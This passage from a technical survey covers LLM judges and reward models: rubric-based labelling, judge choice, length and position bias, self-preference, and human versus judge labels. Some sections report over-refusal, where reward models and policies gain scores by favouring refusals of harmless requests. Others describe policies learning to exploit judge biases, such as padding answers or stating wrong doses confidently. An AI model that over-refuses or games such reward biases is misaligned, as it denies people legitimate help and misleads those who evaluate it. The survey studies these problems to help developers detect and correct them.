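Here ψᵢ is the judge's score on rule i, sim measures how similar the rule's text is to the prompt, and γ, set to 2, controls how much that similarity counts. Scoring two responses on 100 rules takes 200 judgments. The team did this for 63,000 training pairs, then trained a 3-billion-parameter model to predict the five rules directly, so each new pair needs only ten judgments.

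For each of 1,000 new pairs, they marked the response with the higher average score on the five chosen rules as preferred. They then trained an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model further on these preferences. The table compares the results of this and other ways of labelling the pairs.

| Labels for the further training | RewardBench safety score |
|---|---|
| None (the original reward model) | 92.7 |
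| Five rules picked by GPT-4 | 92.8 |
| Five random rules, the same for every pair | 92.9 |
| Five random rules, new for every pair | 93.3 |
| GPT-4's preference, without rules | 93.4 |
| All 100 rules | 93.9 |
| Five rules chosen by the formula | 95.1 |

The final score was the highest on the benchmark's safety leaderboard in January 2025. The improvement of 2.4 points is about 18 of 740 test pairs. The model got about 26 more pairs right where the better response was a refusal and 8 fewer where the better response answered a harmless question that sounded dangerous, so it became more accurate partly by favouring refusals. Some of the lead may also come from tuning, because the team tried different numbers of rules and values of γ on the same benchmark, and using three or ten rules gave only 93.9.

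In another test, the team used the method to relabel pairs from a public dataset of human safety preferences. With 5,000 pairs, the reward model scored 93.7 on the new labels and 91.2 on the original human labels. It again made more errors on harmless questions.

The paper proves that the rules with the largest score differences carry the most information about which response is truly better. The proof assumes that a rule is more reliable when its difference is larger and that errors are independent across rules. But a large difference can also be wrong. In one published example, two responses listed ideas for short videos about pets, and the five selected rules included one on protecting privacy, with a difference of 0.53. In another, the user asked for replies in the voice of Chandler, the sarcastic character from *Friends*. The method rated the less sarcastic reply higher because the rules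 with the largest differences rewarded politeness.

### Changing only the judge

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured how much the choice of judge affects the policy trained with it. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with five different judges, keeping the other training settings the same, and used the medical and scientific prompts and rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues published. None of the five judges is a leading model today. Each judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating.

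GPT-4o-mini marked the medical policies' answers to 3,931 English HealthBench conversations. Because it was also one of the training judges, the team had GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another developer, mark most of the answers again.

| Training judge | Score from GPT-4o-mini (%) | Score from GLM-5.3-Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 25.7 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.6 | 28.5 |
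| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 31.0 | 29.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.2 | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.8 | 33.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9 | 30.8 |
| GPT-4o (an extra run) | 33.5 | 28.5 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, average | 30.7 | |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, average with filter | 34.7 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted | 33.0 | |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted with filter | 36.4 | 35.5 |

Policies trained using the five judges differed by up to 4.3 points on medicine. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, they scored from 34.5% to 40.6%. DeepSeek was nearly the best judge for medicine but the worst for science, so a developer can't assume that a judge that works well in one subject will work well in another.

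The last column matters for anyone who uses a judge to evaluate a judge-trained policy. With GLM-5.3-Flash as the marker, the policy trained by GPT-4o lost 5.1 points, the one trained by GPT-4o-mini lost 3.1, and the one trained by DeepSeek lost 0.7. Part of what the first two policies learned was apparently specific to what OpenAI's models reward.

### Combining two judges

A policy trained with the average of Gemini's and DeepSeek's ratings scored between the policies trained with each judge's ratings alone. *Judging the Judges* proposes two changes to the average.

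The first gives more weight to the judge that is more certain. Instead of taking a single rating from 1 to 5, the method uses the probability p(k) that the judge assigns to each rating k. From these it computes the expected rating E, the variance of the rating and a confidence weight c:

E = Σₖ k · p(k)

c = 1 / (1 + variance)

Suppose one judge gives a 90% probability to a rating of 4 and 10% to a rating of 5. Its expected rating is 4.1, its variance is 0.09 and its weight is 0.92. A second judge gives 2 and 4 a 50% probability each, so its expected rating is 3, its variance is 1 and its weight is 0.5. The weighted average of the two expected ratings is 3.71, compared with a plain average of 3.55.

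The second change is a filter for responses whose two ratings differ by more than a threshold. A filtered response gets the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. Training compares each response with that average, so a filtered response has no effect on the policy. For medicine, the threshold was 30% of the scale's range, or 1.2 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The two ratings in the example differ by 1.1 points, so that response would not be filtered.

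With both changes, DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini together beat the best single judge by 2.5 points, or by 2.3 when GLM-5.3-Flash did the marking. The judge calls for this run cost $4.46, compared with $18.42 for GPT-4o alone. But on the science test, the pair's lead of 41.2% to 40.6% was not statistically significant over five training runs.

The medical results are also less certain than their confidence intervals indicate, because the intervals come from resampling the test conversations, not from repeating the training. In a smaller test of Gemini and DeepSeek on 1,000 conversations with a shorter limit on answers, the policy scored 31.4% with no filter and 33.0% with the 30% threshold, which removed about 5% of responses. With a 35% threshold, which removed 2%, it scored 27.3%. Removing so few responses is unlikely to lower the score by about 4 points, so chance differences between training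 runs may be as large as the differences between judges.

The filter can also discard a response that violates the rubric, so the policy gets no penalty even though one judge caught the violation. In later runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the filter removed 25% of responses, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating in 99.6% of those cases. One rubric required the answer to state that a child's refusal to donate bone marrow should not be overridden. The response argued that overriding it could be justified, yet GPT-4o-mini rated the response 4.99 out of 5, while DeepSeek rated it 1.96. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this risk for safety problems. Subtracting each judge's average rating for a prompt before comparing them would at least separate general leniency from disagreement about a particular response.

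### Length

Judges tend to reward longer responses, and a policy trained on their ratings can learn to write longer ones. In the medical runs of *Judging the Judges*, 4% of answers before training reached 4,000 characters. After training, the share was 16% with Gemini as the judge, 43% with GPT-4o-mini, 76% with DeepSeek and 97% with gpt-oss-120b.

Longer answers may also satisfy more of the rubric. But when the team added a length penalty to the GPT-4o-mini run, the average answer shrank from 3,869 characters to 1,815 and the score on the 1,000 conversations rose slightly, from 29.6% to 31.4%. The test's limit cut off long answers, which may have favored the shorter ones, but the extra text doesn't seem to have added much to the score.

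These judges gave one rating for the whole response. A narrow yes/no criterion such as "states the correct dose" should reduce the effect of length on each mark, because padding doesn't help satisfy it. There is still an incentive to cover every topic that some criterion might mention, unless the rubric includes a length penalty or a criterion against irrelevant material.

### Position

Judges that compare two responses often favour the one in a particular position. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found a similar bias when a judge scores only one response. The prompt listed a description for each score from 1 to 5, and the judge picked one. The team used ten orderings of the descriptions, with every score appearing twice in every position, so a judge unaffected by order would pick each position 20% of the time.

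On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last option 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first, picking it 27.8% of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B's choices were nearly even. On datasets with several responses per prompt, reordering the options changed which response ranked highest on 15% to 41% of prompts.

Reducing the scale to two options didn't remove the bias. For most of the six judges, it was weakest with three or five options and stronger with two or nine. But the two options described overall quality, so the bias could be weaker on a narrow question with a clear answer. The order of the criteria also affected the scores when the judge marked several in one prompt. Marking each criterion separately avoids this second problem but costs more.

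A developer can reduce the effect of a judge's position bias by shuffling the options over several calls and averaging the marks. Three orderings gave about two-thirds of the benefit of ten. Agreement with human ratings improved mainly for judges with a strong position bias, so it is worth measuring the bias before paying for repeated calls.

### The judge's own outputs

A judge may also grade responses more leniently when it or a related model wrote them. To measure this, Pombal and colleagues looked only at criteria that a response had failed and counted how often the judge wrongly passed it. They divided this false-pass rate for the judge's own responses by the rate for unrelated models' responses. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

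The table shows some of the results on code, where each criterion was whether the program passed one test.

| Judge | Correct marks | Ratio of false-pass rates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91% | 6.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65% | 0.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 46% | 1.5 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, but it also had by far the highest ratio of false passes on its own code to false passes on other models' code. An accurate judge rarely passes faulty code from other models, so even a modest number of false passes on its own code produces a high ratio. Favouritism may not be the whole explanation. A model that misreads a problem when writing a program may misread it in the same way when marking the program. Both causes have the same effect on a reward model trained on the labels.

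On simple instructions, most judges' ratios were only slightly above 1, and few of the differences were statistically reliable. On HealthBench, where no program can check the answers, the majority vote of five judges served as the standard. By that standard, GPT-5 overestimated its own score by about 4 points, and self-preference shifted some scores by as much as 10 points. Criteria about communication and referring emergencies were more vulnerable to self-preference than criteria about accuracy. Negative criteria, which take points off when a response meets them, were also more vulnerable.

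Language-model judges show much less self-preference when they mark yes/no criteria than when they compare responses in pairs. Yes/no criteria did no better than a single overall score, though, and marking them one at a time was slightly worse than marking them all together. A majority vote of judges from five model families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. A developer can avoid the most direct form of self-preference by choosing a judge from a different family than the policy.

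### Questions the judge can't answer

The judges' accuracy on "passes this test" ranged from worse than chance to nearly perfect, even though the criterion is narrow and objective. A narrow criterion makes the question clear, but a judge may still be unable to answer it. A bigger judge isn't always more accurate. Qwen3-235B marked only 65% of the code criteria correctly, while the much smaller Qwen3-30B marked 79% correctly. If a program can run the test or count the commas, the developer should use the program instead of a judge.

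Judges label factual criteria more reliably when the rubric includes the answer. A judge can check "gives a maximum of 1,200 mg a day" by looking for that number in the response, without having to recall the dose as it would for "states the correct dose". Gunjal and colleagues tested judges on about 3,000 HealthBench prompts, each paired with a practitioner-approved answer and a deliberately altered version of it. Giving the judge a rubric raised its accuracy at every model size, with the largest gains for small judges. Rubrics helped more when they were written with a reference answer. Altered answers may be easier to spot than a policy's own mistakes, so the gain in accuracy could be smaller in training.

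### How the choice of criteria affects accuracy

A bad rubric can be worse than no rubric. Shen and colleagues compared several ways of writing criteria, using GPT-4o both to write the criteria and to judge the responses. They used the same two test sets on which they had evaluated their correction for overlapping criteria. One is JudgeBench, where one response in each pair is objectively correct, and the other records human preferences.

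| Criteria given to the judge | JudgeBench | Human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Written after reading sample responses | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| Recursive Rubric Decomposition | 73.3% | 73.7% |

Criteria written from the prompt alone tend to be generic, such as "clear" or "relevant". If both responses meet them, the marks don't show which response is correct, and the criteria may distract the judge from the error that matters.

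Shen and colleagues' method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition, starts with criteria based on eight sample responses. If more than two of the eight satisfy a criterion, a language model splits it into more specific ones. For example, "warns people with medical conditions" might become separate criteria for stomach ulcers, kidney disease and pregnancy. The method discards new criteria that repeat old ones or favour a response from a weak model over one from a strong model. It stops after rejecting 15 proposals. On JudgeBench, this increased the average number of criteria the judge had to mark from 7.4 to about 20.

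The sample responses account for much of the improvement. Accuracy on JudgeBench was 73.3% with samples from both GPT-4o and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, 72.4% with samples from Gemini alone, and 62.3% with samples from GPT-4o alone. On questions with a correct answer, Gemini's samples could contain the solution, which then ended up in the criteria. That is a legitimate way to improve a rubric, but it means that splitting criteria doesn't explain the whole improvement. The gain on human preferences is better evidence for the method itself, because there is often no single solution to copy.

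Discarding criteria that favour the weak model can also remove valid criteria, because a weaker model can be better in some respects, such as brevity.

### Why agreement between judges proves little

Language-model judges often make the same mistakes because developers train many models on similar data or on one another's outputs. Agreement among several judges is therefore a less reliable substitute for human labels than it would be if the judges made independent mistakes.

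Suppose several judges each give the correct yes/no mark 80% of the time. The table compares a case where their errors are independent with one where they all get the same 10% of items wrong and err independently on the rest.

| | Independent errors | Half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each judge | 80% | 80% |
| Two judges agree | 68% | 82% |
| Accuracy when two judges agree | 94% | 86% |
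| Accuracy of a majority of three | 90% | 87% |
| Best possible accuracy of a very large panel | 100% | 90% |

When judges share errors, they agree more often, but their agreement is less reliable evidence that a label is correct. Adding judges can't bring the panel above 90%, and a reward model's training data would consistently repeat the panel's mistakes.

In *Judging the Judges*, all five single-judge policies and both filtered two-judge policies scored 1 to 6 points lower than the untrained model on HealthBench conversations about medical emergencies. The judges may have caused these drops, and adding a second judge didn't prevent them. But the category has only 132 conversations, and all the runs used rubrics from the same source, so the rubrics could be the cause instead.

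Disagreement between judges is more informative than agreement. If two judges give opposite marks on a yes/no criterion with a definite answer, one of them must be wrong. Pombal and colleagues found that low agreement helped identify the criteria most affected by self-preference. A developer can use disagreement to find problems, but needs evidence from another source to show that the marks the judges agree on are right.

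### Measuring the judge against people

Developers usually check a judge's reliability with a check set, a sample of responses that qualified people label on the same criteria without seeing the judge's labels. They should calculate accuracy separately for each criterion, and count wrongly passed responses separately from wrongly failed ones.

Suppose people mark 100 answers on "states the correct dose" and find that 80 pass and 20 fail. A language-model judge passes 76 of the 80 correct answers, but also 12 of the 20 incorrect ones. Its overall accuracy is 84%, but it misses 60% of the wrong doses. Training a policy on its labels would do little to discourage wrong doses.

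Twenty failures are too few to measure that 60% well, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%. Narrowing the interval to about 10 points either way would take about 90 failures, or 450 answers at the same failure rate. When every prompt has its own rubric, no single criterion appears that often, so the developer has to group similar criteria, such as all those about doses or all those about tone.

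The developer can also use the human-marked check set to find systematic errors by comparing the judge's false-pass rate for short and long responses, or for responses from different models. If the judge wrongly passes 10% of short responses and 30% of long ones, more labels from the same judge won't fix this, but the developer can use the human marks to correct its labels during training.

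## Do people's labels or a judge's labels train the better reward model?

Reward models trained on people's labels tend to be more accurate than those trained on a judge's labels when the number of labels is the same and people also label the test. The difference is usually a few points, and judge labels are so cheap that a developer can collect many more of them. In the best-known experiment, the two kinds of labels led to equally good policies on two of three tasks. Most of this evidence comes from pairwise preferences or simple categories. No study seems to have tested rubric criteria directly by having people and a judge mark the same responses, then training the same small reward model on each set of marks.

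### What a fair comparison holds fixed

In a fair comparison, people and the judge should label the same responses, use the same rubric and give the same kind of label. The two reward models should share a backbone and a loss. The report should name the judge, because changing only the judge changed the scores of Liu and colleagues' medical policies by up to 4.3 points. It should also specify who the human labelers were, since crowd workers and physicians are different sources of labels.

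The researcher then has to fix either the number of labels, to see which source gives better ones, or the total spent on them, to see which source is better value. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) puts the price of one pairwise preference at $0.67 from a person and $0.06 from GPT-4. At those prices, $10,000 buys about 15,000 human labels or 167,000 judge labels.

A badly phrased question can make a judge look worse than it is. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), Llama 3.1 405B agreed with human preferences about harmlessness 82% of the time when it scored each response separately, but only 60% when it compared two responses directly. The training method can also affect which labels work better. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) used labels from a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal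 states. In a small human evaluation, the policy trained on these labels did better than one trained on 50,000 original preference labels under one loss, but worse under another.

The choice of test labels alone can determine which reward model scores higher. Suppose people and a judge disagree systematically on 10% of responses. A reward model that copies people's labels perfectly scores 100% on a test that people labelled and 90% on a test that the judge labelled. A model that copies the judge's labels perfectly scores 90% on the first test and 100% on the second. Neither test shows who was right about the disputed 10%.

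This effect can be large. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), researchers had Llama assign 20 categories to 200 quotations. Its average F1 score was 0.44 against the majority vote of crowd workers and 0.62 against GPT-4's labels. Having people review a model's suggestions doesn't solve the problem, because measuring against the reviewed labels also inflated the models' scores. Rounding can also matter. In one comparison by Rao and Callison-Burch, the automated marks averaged 0.46 levels below the human ones when the researchers rounded the raters' average half up, but there was no gap when they rounded it down.

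A better test uses a standard that neither source supplied, such as a program that checks the answer or a separate panel of experts. Researchers can instead train a policy with each reward model and have people compare the policies' outputs without knowing which policy produced each one.

### Two sets of labels for the same pairs

Lee and colleagues' experiment at Google meets most of these conditions, although its models are now several generations old. The team used three public datasets of human preferences, with 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and more than 40,000 pairs each for helpful and harmless dialogue. PaLM 2 L, a large language model, labelled the same pairs. The team presented each pair in both orders and averaged the resulting probabilities to reduce position bias. All the reward models and policies started from versions of the much smaller PaLM 2 XS.

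| Task | Accuracy of reward model, human labels | Accuracy of reward model, judge labels | Policy result, human labels | Policy result, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue | 76.0% | 67.8% | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 69.7% | 76% | 88% |

For summaries and helpful dialogue, the policy result is how often human evaluators preferred the trained policy to the starting one. For harmless dialogue, it is the share of responses they rated harmless, which was 64% for the starting policy. In direct comparisons, evaluators preferred the judge-trained policy 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful dialogue. Neither figure differs significantly from a tie.

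Reward models trained on people's labels were 2 to 8 points more accurate than those trained on a judge's labels, but their policies were no better. One reason is that the accuracy test used preferences from the same datasets as the human training labels. Accuracy on that test also didn't predict the better policy when only the judge's prompt changed. The reward model was 77.9% accurate when trained on labels from a short prompt and 74.2% accurate when trained on labels from a detailed prompt with written reasoning, yet evaluators preferred the policy from the detailed prompt in 59% of comparisons.

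The harmlessness result is less impressive than it looks because the measure doesn't penalize unnecessary refusals. A policy that refused every request would count as perfectly harmless. The team also chose the judge's prompts by checking them against human preferences, so the judge had some human help.

The labels also differed in format, because each person chose one answer (a hard label) while the judge gave a probability. According to *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026), a student model can learn more from slightly wrong probabilities than from hard labels, provided the errors are smaller than the noise in the hard labels. If 70% of people would prefer answer A, a single vote, counted as 1 for A and 0 otherwise, has an average squared error of 0.21 relative to 0.7. A judge that gives 0.6 has a squared error of 0.01. With many votes on similar pairs, however,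 the human average approaches 0.7 while the judge stays at 0.6. The judge's labels may therefore have done well partly because of their format, which people could match if several of them voted on each pair.

### Rule-Based Rewards

OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards are closer to a rubric because they use a judge's marks on single criteria. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) wanted a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests briefly and politely without refusing harmless ones. They wrote 21 short yes/no statements about a response, called propositions, such as "contains a short apology" and "contains judgmental language". Written rules define which combinations are ideal, flawed or unacceptable for each kind of request. For example, the ideal refusal of a request for malware contains only an apology and a statement that the chatbot can't help.

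A grader, which is a large language model with a separate prompt for each proposition, estimates the probability that the proposition is true. The system multiplies and rescales these probabilities to get the chance that the response belongs to each of five overall classes, such as "ideal". Depending on the kind of request, this gives 18 to 23 features φᵢ. A linear model weights them, and the system adds the result to the score from a reward model for helpfulness:

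R(total) = R(helpfulness) + Σᵢ wᵢ φᵢ

To fit the weights, the team used about 6,700 prompts with four synthetic responses each. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, they generated an ideal refusal, two refusals with random flaws and a response with the forbidden content. They had asked for each flaw deliberately, so they knew the ranking without having people label it. The weights minimize a hinge loss, averaged over pairs of responses:

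max(0, 1 − [R(better) − R(worse)])

The loss is zero once the better response leads by at least 1. It is 0.6 if the better response leads by 0.4, and 1.5 if it trails by 0.5. Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, it doesn't keep falling as the lead grows beyond 1. Fitting so few weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts for each kind of request were enough.

Only the linear model is lightweight. The grader was about the size of GPT-4 and had to grade every response to a safety prompt during training. Average accuracy fell with grader size, from 93.6% for the largest grader to 43.8% for the smallest.

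For comparison, the team trained a policy with human safety labels. Experienced annotators rated four responses per prompt from 1 to 7, and the team trained the reward model on these ratings. Researchers from the team then evaluated the policies' answers without seeing which policy had produced them.

| Training data | Free of unsafe content | Harmless requests answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
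| Helpfulness and human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness and Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so it treats an unsafe answer and an unnecessary refusal as equally bad. By F1, adding human safety labels was worse than no safety training. A developer who worries more about unsafe answers could reasonably prefer the human-trained policy. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, 99.8% of that policy's answers had no unsafe content, compared with 96.0% for Rule-Based Rewards and 69.3% for training on helpfulness alone. Those three figures come from an automated grader with the same propositions, but two independent classifiers also rated the human-trained policy safer than the Rule-Based Rewards policy.

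The over-refusal came largely from the choice of responses to label. The first human-trained policy refused every harmless request in the test. Only a third of the harmless training prompts came with a low-rated refusal, so the reward model's training data contained three good refusals for every bad one. The team fixed this by replacing one response to each harmless prompt with a refusal, and the table shows the policy after this change. If a judge had labelled the original responses correctly, the data would still have had too few bad refusals.

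The experiment can't isolate the effect of the label source. The human labels were overall ratings that a reward model learned to predict, while the grader's marks on propositions went directly into the reward. The policies also learned from different example answers before reinforcement learning.

A medium-sized policy's F1 on the internal test was 81.5 when the team cut the human data to 518 responses, 85.7 with all the human data and 94.1 with Rule-Based Rewards. The team chose 518 to match the number of responses they had marked by hand for the grader, but Rule-Based Rewards also used nearly 27,000 synthetic responses. Adding the rule score to the reward model trained on human safety labels raised F1 from 85.7 to 93.9, mainly by reducing unnecessary refusals.

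People still wrote the guidelines and rules, and their preferences trained the helpfulness reward model. The researchers also marked the propositions for 518 responses: 268 to requests the chatbot should fulfil, 132 to requests it should briefly refuse and 118 to requests concerning self-harm. They used these marks to revise the grader's prompts by hand until its mistakes became rare. They measured its 93.6% accuracy on the same responses, so the grader could be less accurate on new ones.

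### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The closest recent evidence to rubric labels comes from mathematics, where process reward models score each step of a solution. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares models trained on human and judge labels for these steps. When each model picked the best of eight solutions, the average score was 65.3% with the judge-trained model and 64.9% with the human-trained one. But the human-trained model was better on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step. It was also trained on fewer samples, 264,000 compared with 860,000 for the judge-trained model.

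The two training sets covered different problems, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. Human experts also marked the errors in ProcessBench, which could favour the human-trained model, though personal taste affects judgments of a mathematical step less than judgments of a chatbot's tone. Picking a solution with the right final answer is easier, and a model can do it well without locating mistakes precisely. ProcessBench is the more relevant test for a rubric with criteria about individual steps or claims.

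*LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026) controls for the number of labels. The researchers trained four small language models to classify tweets, using 1,497 labels from either people or a judge. Human labels gave F1 scores 2.9 to 3.3 points higher. When the judge labelled 11,451 tweets, 7.6 times as many, the gap shrank to between 1.1 and 2.3 points. The judge labels cost under $0.70, including tests of three candidate judges. At that price, a developer would probably collect judge labels first, but the remaining gap suggests that more of them would bring diminishing returns.

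*Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) also found that models trained on judge labels did worse on four classification datasets. Discarding low-confidence labels or combining several labels per item closed only 60–75% of the gap.

A judge's labels can also be more useful than people's. *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025) added more labelled texts to a dataset for predicting a graded empathy score. Labels from a language model helped more than labels from crowd workers in 12 of 18 tests. If the two sources were equally good and the tests independent, one would still win at least 12 tests about a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence for the judge. The study is more useful as a reminder that "human labels" may come from crowd workers who labelled in a hurry.

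Studies of single rubric criteria often compare a small model trained on people's labels with the judge itself. *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2026) trained 20 small classifiers on a biology expert's marks, one for each combination of question and criterion, and compared them with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 as judges. That comparison can help a developer choose between a small model and a judge, but it doesn't show how well the small model would have learned from the judge's marks. The next section covers a recent experiment that compares human and Gemini labels on conversations from the voting site Arena.

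### When a student exceeds its labeller

A reward model can be more accurate than the person or judge that labelled its training data. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, showed this for a different kind of model, a network trained on records of chess games that sometimes played better than every player in the data. The players made different mistakes, so the most common move in a position was often better than a typical player's move. The network could therefore play better by choosing its most probable move instead of sampling from all of them.

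The same thing can happen with rubric labels. Suppose a labeller marks "states the correct dose" wrongly 20% of the time, at random. With enough similar examples, the reward model learns to give correct answers a pass probability of 0.80 and wrong answers 0.20. If it counts everything above 0.5 as a pass, it is always right, although its labeller was right only 80% of the time. In general, a random error rate e shrinks the gap in pass probability between correct and wrong answers from 1 to 1 − 2e, so correct answers still score higher as long as e is below one half.

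Suppose a judge usually marks doses correctly but passes 60% of confidently stated wrong doses. The table shows the pass probabilities that the reward model would learn from each labeller.

| Response | Random errors of 20% | Judge misled by confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct dose | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Wrong dose, stated hesitantly | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Wrong dose, stated confidently | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The judge catches 40% of the confident errors. A reward model with a cut-off of 0.5 catches none, because it copies the judge's most common mark, which is a pass. If the judge passed only 30% of the confident errors, the reward model would catch them all. But a policy usually trains on the probability itself, so it would still receive 0.25 more reward for stating a wrong dose confidently than for stating it hesitantly.

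*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) sets out assumptions under which a student model can avoid repeating its labellers' errors. The assumptions are that the labellers all see the same kinds of input, that their errors are uncorrelated and that the test data resembles the training data. The student also needs enough similar examples to find the pattern and must not simply memorize each label.

In Lee and colleagues' results, one reward model may have outperformed the judge that labelled its training data. PaLM 2 XS agreed with human preferences on 62.7% of the summary pairs it labelled, while the reward model trained on its labels agreed on 66.4% of held-out pairs. The test sets differed, but the labeller's was probably no harder, because it contained only pairs with a clear human preference. The reward model trained on labels from PaLM 2 L, a much better labeller, agreed with human preferences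 less often than its labeller did (74.2% against 78.0%).

Position bias may explain why the reward model trained on PaLM 2 XS's labels did better than PaLM 2 XS itself. When the team swapped the two summaries, PaLM 2 XS chose the same position 56% of the time, which shows a strong bias. The reward model couldn't learn this bias because it scored one summary at a time, with no information about position. Any bias left after the team averaged the two orders would have acted as noise in the training labels. A bias towards long or confident responses is more harmful because those features are in the text the reward model scores, so it can learn to reward them.

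Using several judges doesn't guarantee uncorrelated errors. On all seven sets of graded marks that Rao and Callison-Burch examined, judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. For example, when human experts in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) marked a rubric criterion as failed, three judges agreed 89–98% of the time, but the judges were stricter overall, probably because they treated partly satisfied criteria differently. Being equally strict with every response to a prompt wouldn't change the ranking, but being strict about partial answers does, and a reward model can learn that strictness.

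People make systematic errors too. When comparing responses about self-harm, some of OpenAI's annotators preferred those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to people in other countries.

### Cost, expertise and changing rubrics

Judge labels are now much cheaper than in 2023, as the tweet experiment shows, although long responses cost more to label than tweets. Lee and colleagues' figure of $0.67 per human label covered only reading and classifying the text, not training the annotators or paying the higher rates that experts charge.

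The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes judges as generally more consistent than people and best suited to well-defined tasks. It recommends people where the context is subtle or subjective. Lee and colleagues regard carefully trained human experts as the gold standard in medicine and law. For criteria that need such expertise, a small set of expert labels may be more useful than a large set from a judge.

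Rare failures are expensive to find. If one response in 200 recommends a dangerous dose, a developer needs about 20,000 labels to find 100 examples. Those labels would cost $13,400 from people and $1,200 from a judge at the 2023 prices. But a judge that catches 40% of the dangerous doses and wrongly fails 5% of the other responses would flag 1,035 responses, and only 40 of them would be dangerous. The reward model would learn very little about dangerous doses from those labels.

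Mu and colleagues generated flawed responses on purpose, so they didn't have to search for them. This also works with human labellers, and would have prevented the shortage of bad refusals in the team's human data. But deliberate flaws may be easier to recognize than the ones a policy produces by itself.

Judges have the clearest advantage over people when the rubric changes. Mu and colleagues could edit a grader's prompt and immediately relabel all their data. With human annotators, they had to audit samples every week, clarify the instructions and sometimes discard or replace old labels. A small reward model would still need retraining, but a judge can replace a few thousand labels for a few dollars. People would also have to label a new check set for any criterion whose meaning had changed, because the old labels could no longer be used to test whether the judge was applying it correctly.

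## What happens to the learned reward when human and judge labels are pooled?

Pooling puts human and judge labels into one training set and treats them alike. The reward model then learns an average of the two sources' preferences, weighted towards the source with more labels. That is usually the judge, because its labels are cheap. If the judge's errors are random, pooling mostly shrinks the differences between scores. If the judge consistently gives high scores to something people dislike, the reward model can learn to do the same.

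### The average that the model learns

Consider pairs in which one answer is longer than the other but no more accurate. Let h be the probability that a person prefers the longer answer, j the probability that the judge does, and s the judge's share of the labels on such pairs. A label drawn from the pool favours the longer answer with probability

p = (1 − s)h + s j

Let d be the longer answer's score minus the shorter one's. The average Bradley–Terry loss on these labels is

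−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d))

Its derivative with respect to d is σ(d) − p. This is zero when σ(d) = p, so the loss is lowest at

d = log(p / (1 − p))

A model flexible enough to give each kind of pair its own score gap therefore learns the log-odds of the averaged probability. The loss does not account for who supplied each label, so adding more labels in the same proportions only brings the model closer to this value.

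The same derivation works for yes/no marks on a criterion. The learned pass probability is the average of the two sources' pass rates, weighted by their shares of the labels. The judge described earlier passes 60% of confidently stated wrong doses. If people pass only 5% and the judge supplies nine labels in ten, the reward model learns a pass probability of 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.545 for these answers. Trained on the human labels alone, it would learn 0.05.

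### Random and systematic errors

The table applies the formula to two cases. In the first, 20% of labels are flipped at random. In the second, people prefer the longer answer with probability 0.3, the judge prefers it with probability 0.7, and the judge supplies 90% of the labels.

| Comparison | People's probability | Pooled probability | Score gap from people's labels | Score gap from the pool |
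|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer against worse, random flips | 0.90 | 0.74 | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| Longer answer against shorter, biased judge | 0.30 | 0.66 | −0.85 | 0.66 |

The 0.74 comes from 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2. The gap halves but keeps its sign. The main drawback is that more labels are needed. Showing that the better answer wins more than half the time, with the same statistical confidence, takes about six times as many labels at 0.74 as at 0.90.

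The 0.66 comes from 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7, and here the sign reverses. A policy trained on this reward would learn to write longer answers, although people prefer shorter ones. With these preferences, the sign reverses when the judge supplies more than half the labels. In general, it reverses when the judge's share exceeds (0.5 − h) / (j − h), provided h and j are on opposite sides of 0.5. If people preferred the longer answer with probability 0.1 and the judge with probability 0.6, the judge would need to supply more than 80% of the labels to reverse the sign. A developer with 1,000 human labels can therefore make the reward model worse each time they buy more judge labels.

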